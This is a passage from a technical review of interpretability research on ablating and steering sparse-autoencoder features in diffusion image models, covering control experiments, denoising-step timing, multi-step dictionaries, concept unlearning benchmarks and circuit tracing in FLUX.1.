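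The same method would work for an SAE feature. For the toy activation at the start of this section, removal subtracts $(4,0)$, and the shuffled version subtracts $(0,4)$. A real activation has a thousand or more numbers, so the change can be shuffled in many ways. The test should measure the content in question as well as the change to the whole picture. Suppose zeroing the hat feature removes the hat from 60 of 100 pictures, while shuffled changes of the same size remove it from 8 and zeroing other active features removes it from 12. That would be good evidence for the feature, even if all three edits had the same LPIPS. The evidence would be weak if the shuffled changes removed the hat from 55 pictures.

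Both kinds of edit are easier to interpret when tested at several strengths. Removing a quarter, half and all of the coefficient shows whether the hat fades gradually or disappears abruptly at some point. If it disappears only at $\beta=-6$, the model didn't depend on the feature at its ordinary strength. The controls need the same range of strengths, and a researcher who reports the feature's result at its best strength must also report each control's result at its own best strength. Otherwise the choice of strength could produce the whole difference between the feature and the controls.

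RIEBench and the benchmark by Xu and colleagues both keep the seed fixed and test several strengths, but neither includes random active features or shuffled directions for comparison. The closest substitute is the comparison between the two ways of searching. Both searches return one direction from the same dictionary, and the program selects the strength in the same way, yet the average gain on SANA-Sprint was 21.8 with the search for the full phrase and 30.6 with the other. Selecting the strength can't explain that gap by itself, so the choice of direction matters. But the search for the full phrase still finds features related to dresses or to red, so its average gain doesn't indicate what an unrelated direction would score.

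## When during generation a feature matters

A diffusion model that takes 50 denoising steps runs each of its layers at least 50 times to generate one picture. A researcher who ablates a feature therefore has to choose the steps at which to ablate it, as well as the layer and the locations.

Each step starts from the latent that the previous step produced. Suppose a researcher zeroes a hat feature only at step 5 of 50 while the model draws a man in a hat. This slightly changes the latent and the activations at step 6, and the change passes through every remaining step. It may grow, for instance if the model starts to draw hair where the hat would have been. It may also disappear, because the prompt, which mentions a hat, still guides steps 6 to 50. A change made at step 50 can't grow or disappear in this way, because no steps follow it.

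Zeroing the feature at every step avoids choosing steps to ablate, but it doesn't show which steps matter. If the hat is gone by step 10, the feature's coefficient may be zero from then on, leaving nothing to remove later. To find out when the feature matters, the researcher has to ablate it during some steps and not others.

### Removing a cat early or late

Mazur and colleagues suppressed a group of text-stream features for "cat" in the four-step model FLUX.1[schnell]. This removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two. However, suppression in their experiments usually means multiplying a feature's activation by a large negative number, such as −60, so zero ablation would probably give a different rate.

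Their circuit tracing suggests why the late edits had no effect. For 20 features in the image stream, they calculated how much of the traced influence came from each stream. The text stream supplied 89.9% at the first step and 5.4% at the last. By then the image stream presumably contains the cat already, and the model hardly uses the text features. Cat features in the image stream could still matter at the last two steps, but the late edits didn't change those features.

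The timing also depends on the model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still supplied about 36% of the influence at the last of four steps with matching noise levels.

Surkov and colleagues added features, rather than removing them, during different windows of 25-step generations with the base Stable Diffusion XL model. Some windows were only five steps long. The later they started, the more of the original picture survived. Features of up.0.1, which mostly affect colour and texture, began to work later than those of down.2.1, which affect composition. These results are judgements by eye on selected examples.

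### Layout first, then style

Tinaz and colleagues used more pictures to measure the effect of timing. They divided a 50-step generation with Stable Diffusion 1.4 into early (the first 40%), middle (the next 40%) and final (the last 20%) stages. In each stage they edited the middle block of the U-Net, using their SAEs for the first, halfway and last steps, respectively.

To test layout, the researchers tried to move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture. They added the directions of all features named after the object inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They tested ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog. A segmentation model located the object, and the edit counted as a success if the object's centre was in the chosen quarter. An edit with no effect would succeed 25% of the time, because the object would stay in the same quarter whichever of the four they chose.

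For style, the researchers added one feature's direction at every location. The features stood for a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings. They tested the edits on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the words attached to the feature. They used LPIPS to measure how much the picture changed.

| Stage | Layout edits that succeeded | Style edits that succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS after style edit |
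|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Early edits usually put the object where the researchers wanted it. This adds causal evidence for their finding that features at the first step already predict the rough layout. Early style edits rearranged the picture but didn't give it the intended style at any strength they tried.

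By the middle stage, layout edits had mostly stopped working. When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into a second book. Such cases may explain why the score is a little above 25%. Style edits worked best at this stage and left the objects in place. In the final stage, both kinds of edit changed only fine texture.

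The layout scores come from edits of unequal strength, with the strength setting at 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early edits need a high setting because the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted pass carry information around the edited block. The middle edits already distorted the pictures at 400, so a higher setting might not have moved anything. But the drop from 80% to 35% could partly reflect the weaker edit.

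The style scores favour the middle stage in a different way. The researchers picked the style features from the halfway dictionary and then looked for features with similar names in the other two. The names come from an object detector, which describes styles poorly, so the early "cartoon" feature may just have been a bad match. The success rates also overstate how well the edits work, because any rise in similarity counts as a success. An edit that moved the similarity up or down at random would succeed about half the time. The average rise is tiny for the 69% and 78% rates, and about three times as large for the 93% rate.

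Most of these edits are also steering rather than ablation, so they don't show when an unedited picture depends on a feature.

### Dictionaries for more than one step

Features had to be matched by name because each stage had its own dictionary. Separate dictionaries can fit each step closely, but they don't link a feature at one step to a feature at another. Researchers have tried to solve this in three ways: reusing a dictionary trained on a single step, giving one dictionary the step number as an input, and training one dictionary on whole sequences of steps.

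Reusing trained SAEs at other steps takes the least compute. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on one-step generations with SDXL Turbo. Without further training, the explained variance stayed high at all four steps of a four-step generation and throughout a 20-step generation with the base model. Switching on the features in the base model still had recognizable effects. One possible reason is that a one-step model has to produce both layout and texture in a single pass, so its activations contain information that the base model spreads over many steps.

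They also compared the coefficients at neighbouring steps and found them very similar for most of the process. But small differences between neighbours can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so five such turns in the same direction make about 90 degrees, or a similarity of zero.

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) instead compared later steps with the first one. They trained one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion XL, and looked at the five features that best represented each concept. In down.2.1, the average overlap between these features and those at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during generation. For objects such as trains and horses, prominent features of down.2.1 were active early and then faded, while features of up.0.1 became more active. A researcher who picks a concept's features at the first step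 and ablates them throughout could therefore miss many of the features that represent it later.

When Lei and Yao suppressed features for a horse or a motorcycle, the model sometimes drew something else, such as a person, often with the original object's shape or position. They attribute this to the early layout, which tends to persist. This fits the results from Stable Diffusion 1.4, although their edits subtracted up to ten times what a feature contributed.

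The dictionary can also take the step number as an input, as in *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026). Before encoding, TIDE scales and shifts each activation by amounts that depend on the step, as the transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell] do. This changes how the encoder detects a feature, but the feature's decoder direction stays the same at every step.

Huang and colleagues tested this on PixArt, a diffusion transformer. On new images, the step input lowered the average squared error of the reconstruction from 0.0126 to 0.0102. They also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, which raised FID from 7.30 to 7.93 with an ordinary SAE and to 7.45 with TIDE. At block 27, the second to last, however, the ordinary SAE did better, with an FID of 7.34 compared with 7.64 for TIDE.

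### Training on whole sequences

An ordinary SAE, with or without the step number, still encodes each step separately. Yeung and colleagues wanted each feature to describe a whole course over time, with one coefficient for the entire generation. An obvious way is to join the activations from all steps into one long vector and train an SAE on that. But much of what is present at one step was already there at the previous one, so most features would end up describing content that the model merely carries forward. Their method, called ReSAE, removes the predictable part first:

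1. Record the update of the U-Net's middle block at six evenly spaced steps of a 50-step generation. Each of the 64 image locations then has a sequence of six vectors.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts each vector from the one before it, and subtract the prediction.
3. Join the first vector and the five remainders into one long vector, and train a single SAE on these long vectors.
4. Use the linear formula to turn each decoder direction back into a sequence of six vectors.

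In symbols, if $a_i$ is the scaled activation at recorded step $i$, the remainder is

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

and the SAE receives $(a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$, after another rescaling. A decoder direction with the parts $u_0, \dots, u_5$ turns back into activations through

$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

Suppose an activation is a single number and the formula predicts that it halves between recorded steps. The recorded values are 8, 4, 5 and 2.5. The formula predicts the second and fourth values correctly, but it predicts 2 for the third, which is 3 too low. The SAE therefore receives the first value followed by the three errors, $(8,0,3,0)$.

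New content entered at the third step, and a feature with the direction $(0,0,1,0)$ and the coefficient 3 describes it completely. Mapping that direction back to the raw values gives $(0,0,1,0.5)$, because the formula carries half of the new content into the fourth step. An SAE trained on the raw values would need a feature that covers both steps.

ReSAE should therefore be better at describing what changes and worse at describing everything that is present. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores at the start of this reference support this. ReSAE explained more of the variance of the unpredicted part than an SAE trained on the raw sequences (0.31 against 0.18), but less of the variance of the raw activations (0.47 against 0.58). ReSAE's advantage on the unpredicted part was largest near the end of generation. At the last recorded step, it explained 0.25 of that part's variance, while the raw-sequence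 SAE explained 0.03.

ReSAE's features are also more tied to particular moments. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the change over time fell between two neighbouring recorded steps, compared with 4% for the raw version. However, this measure uses the same linear formula that ReSAE trains with. The gap was much smaller, 59% against 37%, when the researchers measured the change simply as the difference between neighbouring steps.

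### Finding out when the prompt changed

To test whether the features reveal when a change occurs during generation, Yeung and colleagues took 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench. They started generating each picture with the original prompt, then switched to the edit prompt at step 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50. For each of the 1,160 pictures, they compared the coefficients inside the edited object with those from a generation without a switch. A linear classifier then predicted the switch step from the differences. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

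| Dictionary | Same features at every step? | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | Yes | 45% | 40% |
| Raw sequences | Yes | 31% | 33% |
| One per step, trained on the unpredicted part | No | 63% | 42% |
| One shared by all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% |

The separate dictionaries did best because each of their features belongs to one step, so the features that changed show when the switch happened. With only five features, ReSAE did about as well, and it can also follow a feature over time.

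Earlier switches change the activations more, so a classifier could succeed from the size of the change alone. When the researchers scaled all the differences to the same size, the accuracy of the raw version fell to 27%, while ReSAE's rose to 54%. ReSAE's features therefore contain information about timing beyond the size of the change. A classifier using the activation differences themselves reached 60%, so the sparse description loses only a little of the timing information.

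A simpler test, which needs no classifier, is to take the five features whose coefficients changed most and check when they normally act. This gave the right moment in 60% of cases for ReSAE and 25% for the raw version, because the raw version placed almost every switch at the earliest possible moment.

On a diffusion transformer that generates images of a given object class, ReSAE also did better than a dictionary modelled on TIDE. A classifier given five features reached 62% accuracy with ReSAE and 54% with the other dictionary, compared with 33% for guessing. But when the researchers removed the size of the change, the two were about equal.

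These results show when features respond to a new prompt, which may differ from when they affect the picture. Switching the prompt at step 39 hardly changed most pictures. In 90% of cases, the LPIPS distance inside the edited object was at most about 0.04, compared with about 0.63 for a switch at step 9. Yet the late switch was often detectable in ReSAE's features too, so a feature can evidently respond to a new prompt too late for the prompt to change the picture much. Yeung and colleagues say that the causal role of their features remains open. A natural next test would be to ablate a feature when it normally acts.

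### When an ablation at one step changes nothing

A feature may have no effect at the step where a researcher removes it and still matter at other steps. Suppose that a four-step model can draw a hat at either of its first two steps, and a researcher removes the hat feature at different times:

| Steps without the feature | Pictures in which the hat disappears |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 of 100 |
| Step 2 | 4 of 100 |
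| Steps 1 and 2 | 70 of 100 |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 0 of 100 |

The feature has to be present at only one of the first two steps, and it can be either one, so tests that remove it at a single step would make it seem to do almost nothing. The tests on FLUX.1[schnell] removed the cat features for two steps at a time, so they can't show whether one early step would have been enough.

The choice of dictionary can cause a false negative as well. If a researcher applies a first-step dictionary near the end of generation, the encoder may miss a feature that is present in a slightly different form. The coefficient is then zero, so the ablation removes nothing, and the unchanged picture is not evidence of whether the feature matters. The researcher can detect this problem by checking the coefficients during the chosen steps.

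Researchers can learn more about when a feature matters by removing it from the start up to a chosen step, then from that step to the end, and repeating this for several choices of step. Each test needs its own size-matched control at the same steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, style edits at early steps changed the image far more than edits at the final steps, even though the early ones failed to produce the intended style. Early steps may therefore be more sensitive to any disturbance, and without controls almost every feature could seem to matter most at the beginning.

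## When a concept is spread over several features

Even at the right denoising steps, an ablation can fail because it removes only one of several features that supply the concept. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for "church" in SDXL Turbo, using the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues had released. Suppressing each of the five most active features separately never fully removed the church, whereas suppressing a single feature of down.2.1 removed nudity from the paper's example pictures.

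Their method therefore suppresses several features together. It ranks features with the activity-share score described earlier, picks the block with the highest-scoring feature and keeps every feature there with at least a fifth of the top score. It then multiplies the top feature's coefficient by a negative number, between −5 and −9 depending on the concept, and the other coefficients by smaller negative numbers in proportion to their scores. Finally, it retrains the block to produce the edited output by itself. A classifier checked pictures generated in one step:

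| Concept | Features suppressed | No concept found after the edit | No concept found in unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2 | 94.2% | 7.4% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 95.9% | 57.7% |
| Church | 8 | 84.4% | 1.6% |
| Parachute | 9 | 45.6% | 1.6% |

The two concepts with long feature lists were harder to remove, though four concepts are too few to establish a pattern. The figures come from the retrained block, so they don't show how many churches would disappear if someone suppressed the eight features in the original model.

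Xiahou and colleagues suspect that "church" needs many features because churches consist of distinct parts, such as spires and walls. They also suggest that the SAE may have seen too few varied examples of churches in training. If so, the number of features depends as much on how the SAE was trained as on the diffusion model.

### Why single effects don't add up

If one feature supplies a church's spire and another its arched windows, removing the spire feature may eliminate the spire completely and still leave a church. Checking only whether the picture shows a church would miss this effect, while checking for the spire would detect it.

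Overlapping features are harder to detect. Suppose two features each contribute 4 units to a later layer, which responds to their sum. The table shows two ways the layer might respond. In one, the response can't rise above 5. In the other, only the part of the sum above 5 counts.

| Features present | Response capped at 5 | Response only above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 3 |
| Either one alone | 4 | 0 |
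| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With the cap, each single ablation costs 1 unit, but the joint ablation costs 5. With the threshold, each single ablation costs 3 units, and so does the joint one. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the single effects and $E_{12}$ is the joint effect, their interaction is

$$I = E_{12} - E_1 - E_2$$

The joint effect minus the two single effects is $5-1-1=3$ with the cap and $3-3-3=-3$ with the threshold. The single effects would add up to the joint effect only if the layer passed on the sum unchanged, in which case the single effects would be 4 and 4 and the joint effect 8.

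A researcher who tests only single features would therefore underestimate the pair's combined effect with the cap and count the same 3 units twice with the threshold. Removing both features and then restoring one helps to tell the cases apart. With the cap, restoring either feature brings back 4 of the 5 units, so each is nearly sufficient but not necessary. With the threshold, restoring just one brings back nothing.

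The compute needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of features. The eight church features form 28 pairs and 255 combinations in all, and each combination must be tested on many seeds. Researchers usually remove a whole group chosen by a score instead, which shows what the group does but not which features in it matter.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component can also change what later components contribute, so that part of the original behaviour survives. The most detailed recent evidence comes from language models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

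They changed the core's signal gradually instead of only deleting it. Each true statement had a false partner with nearly the same wording. At $\lambda=1$, a core neuron kept its normal activation for the statement. At $\lambda=0$, it took the midpoint between its activations for the two statements, which removes the difference between true and false. At $\lambda=-1$, it took the partner's activation. Over this range, the contribution of most later neurons and other directions followed a straight line:

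$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The "own" term is the part that doesn't depend on the core. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component opposes the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. These proportions may not hold for the models' other neurons, because the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood.

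Suppose that the core contributes $5\lambda$ to the answer and a counterweight contributes $-2\lambda$. In the unedited model, $\lambda = 1$ and the total is 3. Removing the core's signal takes both contributions to zero, so the answer falls by 3 even though the core contributed 5. The counterweight's contribution rises from −2 to 0 because the ablation removed the signal it was opposing. A researcher might mistake this rise for the model repairing itself, but the counterweight was already active before the ablation.

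Three of the models had two core neurons. Changing both moved the later components more than changing either one alone. When the edits were weak, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the untouched neuron, which still carries part of the signal when they change only one. The same problem arises with overlapping features.

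This study doesn't show that diffusion models compensate in the same way. In these models, later denoising steps can also restore what an edit removed.

### Concept removal as a test of many ablations

The largest tests of suppressing a concept's features come from work on removing unwanted concepts. For *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, which covers 20 objects and 50 artistic styles and comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on them. They trained one SAE for objects and one for styles, on different cross-attention blocks of the U-Net.

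The activity-share score comes from SAeUron, which keeps the features that score above a threshold. This selected an average of 1.9 features per object. Wherever a selected feature's coefficient $c_i$ is higher than its average over the validation pictures, SAeUron replaces it with

$$c_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i\,c_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average coefficient in pictures with the concept, and $\gamma$ is a negative number. With $\gamma=-10$, $\mu_i=0.5$ and $c_i=2$, the new coefficient is −10, while zero ablation would set it to 0. As with the edits at $\beta=-6$ on SDXL Turbo, a successful edit doesn't show that the picture depended on the feature at its ordinary strength.

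When the target was a style, a classifier no longer recognized it in 96.8% of pictures. It still recognized the other styles 98.7% of the time and the objects 98.1% of the time. When the target was an object, the classifier no longer recognized it in 84.2% of pictures. It still recognized the other objects 90.1% of the time and the styles 76.8% of the time.

Cywiński and Deja also tested a simple classifier that used only the coefficients of their selected features. It recognized the objects well at most denoising steps, but a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing. Many other features evidently contain information about the objects too, although some of them may only detect an object without helping to draw it.

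### One feature per concept

SAEmnesia reduces this spread with a training method that assigns each concept to one feature. The highest feature score for "flowers" rose from 0.0166 in SAeUron's dictionary to 0.0404 in SAEmnesia's. Cassano and colleagues found that, through most of the denoising process, the top feature for each object identified it almost as well as all the features together.

On UnlearnCanvas, SAEmnesia removed the target object in 94.7% of pictures, compared with 87.2% when the researchers ran SAeUron from its released code. It also did less damage to other objects and to styles. When they tried to remove nine objects in succession, SAEmnesia removed 92.4% of the targets and SAeUron 64%. But the average recognition rate for everything they wanted to keep fell to 60.9% with SAEmnesia and 48.4% with SAeUron. Giving each concept its own feature therefore didn't prevent the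 edits from interfering with other content.

The right number of features also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Cassano and colleagues used two features for nudity because their training prompts for it were "naked man" and "naked woman". In Surkov and colleagues' dictionary, one feature was enough for the example pictures.

Deliberately misleading prompts can also defeat the removal. Cassano and colleagues used a program to search for five extra tokens that would bring the object back. SAEmnesia's removal rate fell from 97.6% to 57.5%, and SAEuron's from 83.7% to 34.2%. The new tokens may have led the model to draw the object using features that the edit did not change.

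Editing more features can prevent this but may damage related concepts. Shivam and colleagues handle the problem by adjusting the size of a joint edit to each prompt. From the top-scoring features for a celebrity, they form a direction $d$ of length 1 that points from the average coefficients $\mu$ for other people to those for the target. They then edit the coefficients $z$ at each token:

$$z' = z - s\,\max\big((z-\mu)\cdot d,\,0\big)\,d$$

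Suppose one feature stands for Barack Obama's name and another for politicians, with $d=(0.8,0.6)$ and $s=1$. For Obama, $z-\mu$ might be $(3,1)$, so the edit has length $0.8\cdot3+0.6\cdot1=3$. For another politician, $z-\mu$ might be $(0,1)$, so the edit has length 0.6. Subtracting a fixed amount would affect both people equally. This method still affects the other politician because both people share the politician feature.

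### When a ruined picture counts as a success

UnlearnCanvas counts a removal as successful if the classifier doesn't recognize the target, so even a grey blob counts. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how often such damage occurs. A vision-language model found artifacts in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% without an edit. The real rate may be higher, because on a smaller set the model found artifacts in 39.5% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while a majority of 18 human annotators saw them in 90.7%.

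The negative multipliers are a likely cause. With a typical multiplier, about 28% of the edited activation values were outside their original range for both methods. The researchers therefore tried using the SAE only to find the object, and replaced the vectors at those locations with vectors from other parts of the same picture.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized | Pictures with artifacts |
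|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron's features, vectors replaced | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia's features, vectors replaced | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |

Replacing the vectors removed almost as many objects with far fewer artifacts. However, replacement discards everything at those locations, not just one feature. The result therefore shows that the features reliably locate the object, but not that they help generate it.

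The replacement also had to cover a border one location wide around the detected area. Without the border, the removal rate with SAeUron's features fell from 85.4% to 49.1%. A concept can therefore be spread over neighbouring locations as well as over features, and an edit limited to the locations where a feature is active may miss part of it.

Xiahou and colleagues found an even more extreme case on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron's removal rate averaged 97.4% across their four concepts, but its FID on prompts without the target was 267, compared with 65 to 87 for the other methods they tested. A high removal rate is weak evidence that a feature represents a concept if ablating the feature also damages the rest of the picture.

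### Tracing a circuit in FLUX.1

All these methods choose features by when they are active, so they can miss a feature that affects a concept without being active on its name. Mazur and colleagues search for such features in FLUX.1[schnell] by tracing what activates a chosen target feature:

1. Choose a target feature at one layer, stream, position and denoising step, and run the model on a prompt.
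2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error so that the output stays the same.
3. Fix the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalization layers at their values for this prompt. With the set of active features also fixed, the rest of the computation is linear.
4. Split the target's input into contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors, the prompt tokens and the noisy latent, plus a constant.
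5. Repeat the split for the most influential earlier features. Each graph takes up to 1,000 such calculations, or about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics processor.
6. Combine the contributions of each feature from all positions. Then keep the features that account for 80% of the influence within each stream, and the connections that account for 98% of what remains.
7. Form a hypothesis from the graph and test it by changing features while the real model generates pictures.

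For example, the prompt "a white stop sign" often gives a red sign. Suppose the input to a feature for red areas is the sum of +6 from stop-sign features, −3 from features for "white", +0.7 from errors and inputs, and a constant of −0.7. The total is 3, so the "red" feature is active despite the prompt. Without the stop-sign features, the total would be −3 and the "red" feature would be inactive.

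This is only a prediction, because removing features in the real model can also change the attention weights and activate other features. The researchers therefore need the final step.

### Testing features chosen from the graph

Mazur and colleagues ten times had annotators compare originals with edited pictures, without telling them which edit had produced each one. They labelled 4,099 items. Five of the experiments had three annotators, who agreed well, and the other five had one each. As in the timing experiment, most edits used large multipliers, such as −15 or −80.

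The clearest comparison uses objects that the model tends to draw in red. The researchers wrote eight prompts that specify another colour and ran each with 30 seeds. They suppressed the "red" feature either alone or together with three text features, which they chose in four different ways.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
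| "Red" alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and three that contrast most with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and three that are often active together with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Suppressing the graph's features along with "red" gave the requested colour far more often than suppressing "red" alone. This is good evidence that the object's usual colour reaches the picture through several features. The evidence that a graph is needed to find them is weaker, because the difference between 82.1% and 76.7% was not statistically significant.

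The graph's set destroyed fewer objects than the frequently co-active features did. It destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry, but only about three objects in the other 210 pictures. When a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, however, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant. The graph's features also did better than the frequently co-active ones on FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, based on a vision-language model's labels.

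Another experiment shows a joint effect much larger than the sum of the single ones. One text feature is active on the word "dog" and reduces the activity of features for cats. Mazur and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats by suppressing the dog features, this cat-suppressing feature, or both:

| Edit, with the multiplier in brackets | Pictures with a cat |
|---|---|
| Dog features (−60) | 1 of 36 |
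| Cat-suppressing feature (−60) | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features (−20) and cat-suppressing feature (−30) | 13 of 36 |

Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 pictures but almost never produced a cat. Ablating the cat-suppressing feature by itself would have made it seem irrelevant. However, the joint edit used weaker multipliers, and the researchers didn't test the dog features alone at −20, so some of the 13 cats might have appeared with that edit too.

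The graphs also revealed features that affect an object's identity more than its shape. For "baseball bat", five features were active on the name and five others on related words such as "glove" and "batter". Suppressing the related-word features left a plain wooden stick or something similar in 87.5% of pictures, compared with 27.1% when the name features were suppressed. Suppressing both groups left a recognizable bat in only 2.1%. The 87.5% figure depends heavily on who judges the pictures, since the vision-language model judged that the object had lost its identity but kept its shape in only 37.5% of them.

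Mazur and colleagues suppressed a text feature for "left" and amplified one for "right" to move a red object from the left to the right of the picture. At a strength of 10, both edits together worked in 85% of pictures, while suppressing "left" alone worked in 39%. Suppressing "left" alone reached 78% at a strength of 30, so much of the advantage of combining the edits may come from the larger total edit.

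Some features with a convincing place in a graph had little effect. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the researchers amplified text features for emptiness. The cat was absent from 12.5% of the pictures, compared with 8.75% without the edit. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from every picture.

### Limits of the circuit experiments

During these edits, a transcoder replaces the MLP that contains the feature, so the transcoder's reconstruction error could also change the picture. When the researchers suppressed two layer-11 features that the graph ranked as unimportant for reflections, all 85 pictures stayed the same, which suggests that the transcoder caused no visible change at that layer. The result is weaker evidence that the graph identifies the right features, because the same multiplier makes a smaller change when a feature is less active.

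Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and followed up those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They say they didn't choose graphs based on whether the edit later worked, but the success rates still apply only to the graphs they chose. They tested most edits at only one or two strengths.

Each graph explains only the input to one feature at one position and step, not a whole picture. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph can show what information attention carries but not why the model attends to a particular place. The transcoders cover only the first 16 of FLUX.1[schnell]'s 57 blocks. An edit's effect also passes through the other 41 blocks before reaching the picture, and later features there could strengthen or offset it without appearing in the graph.
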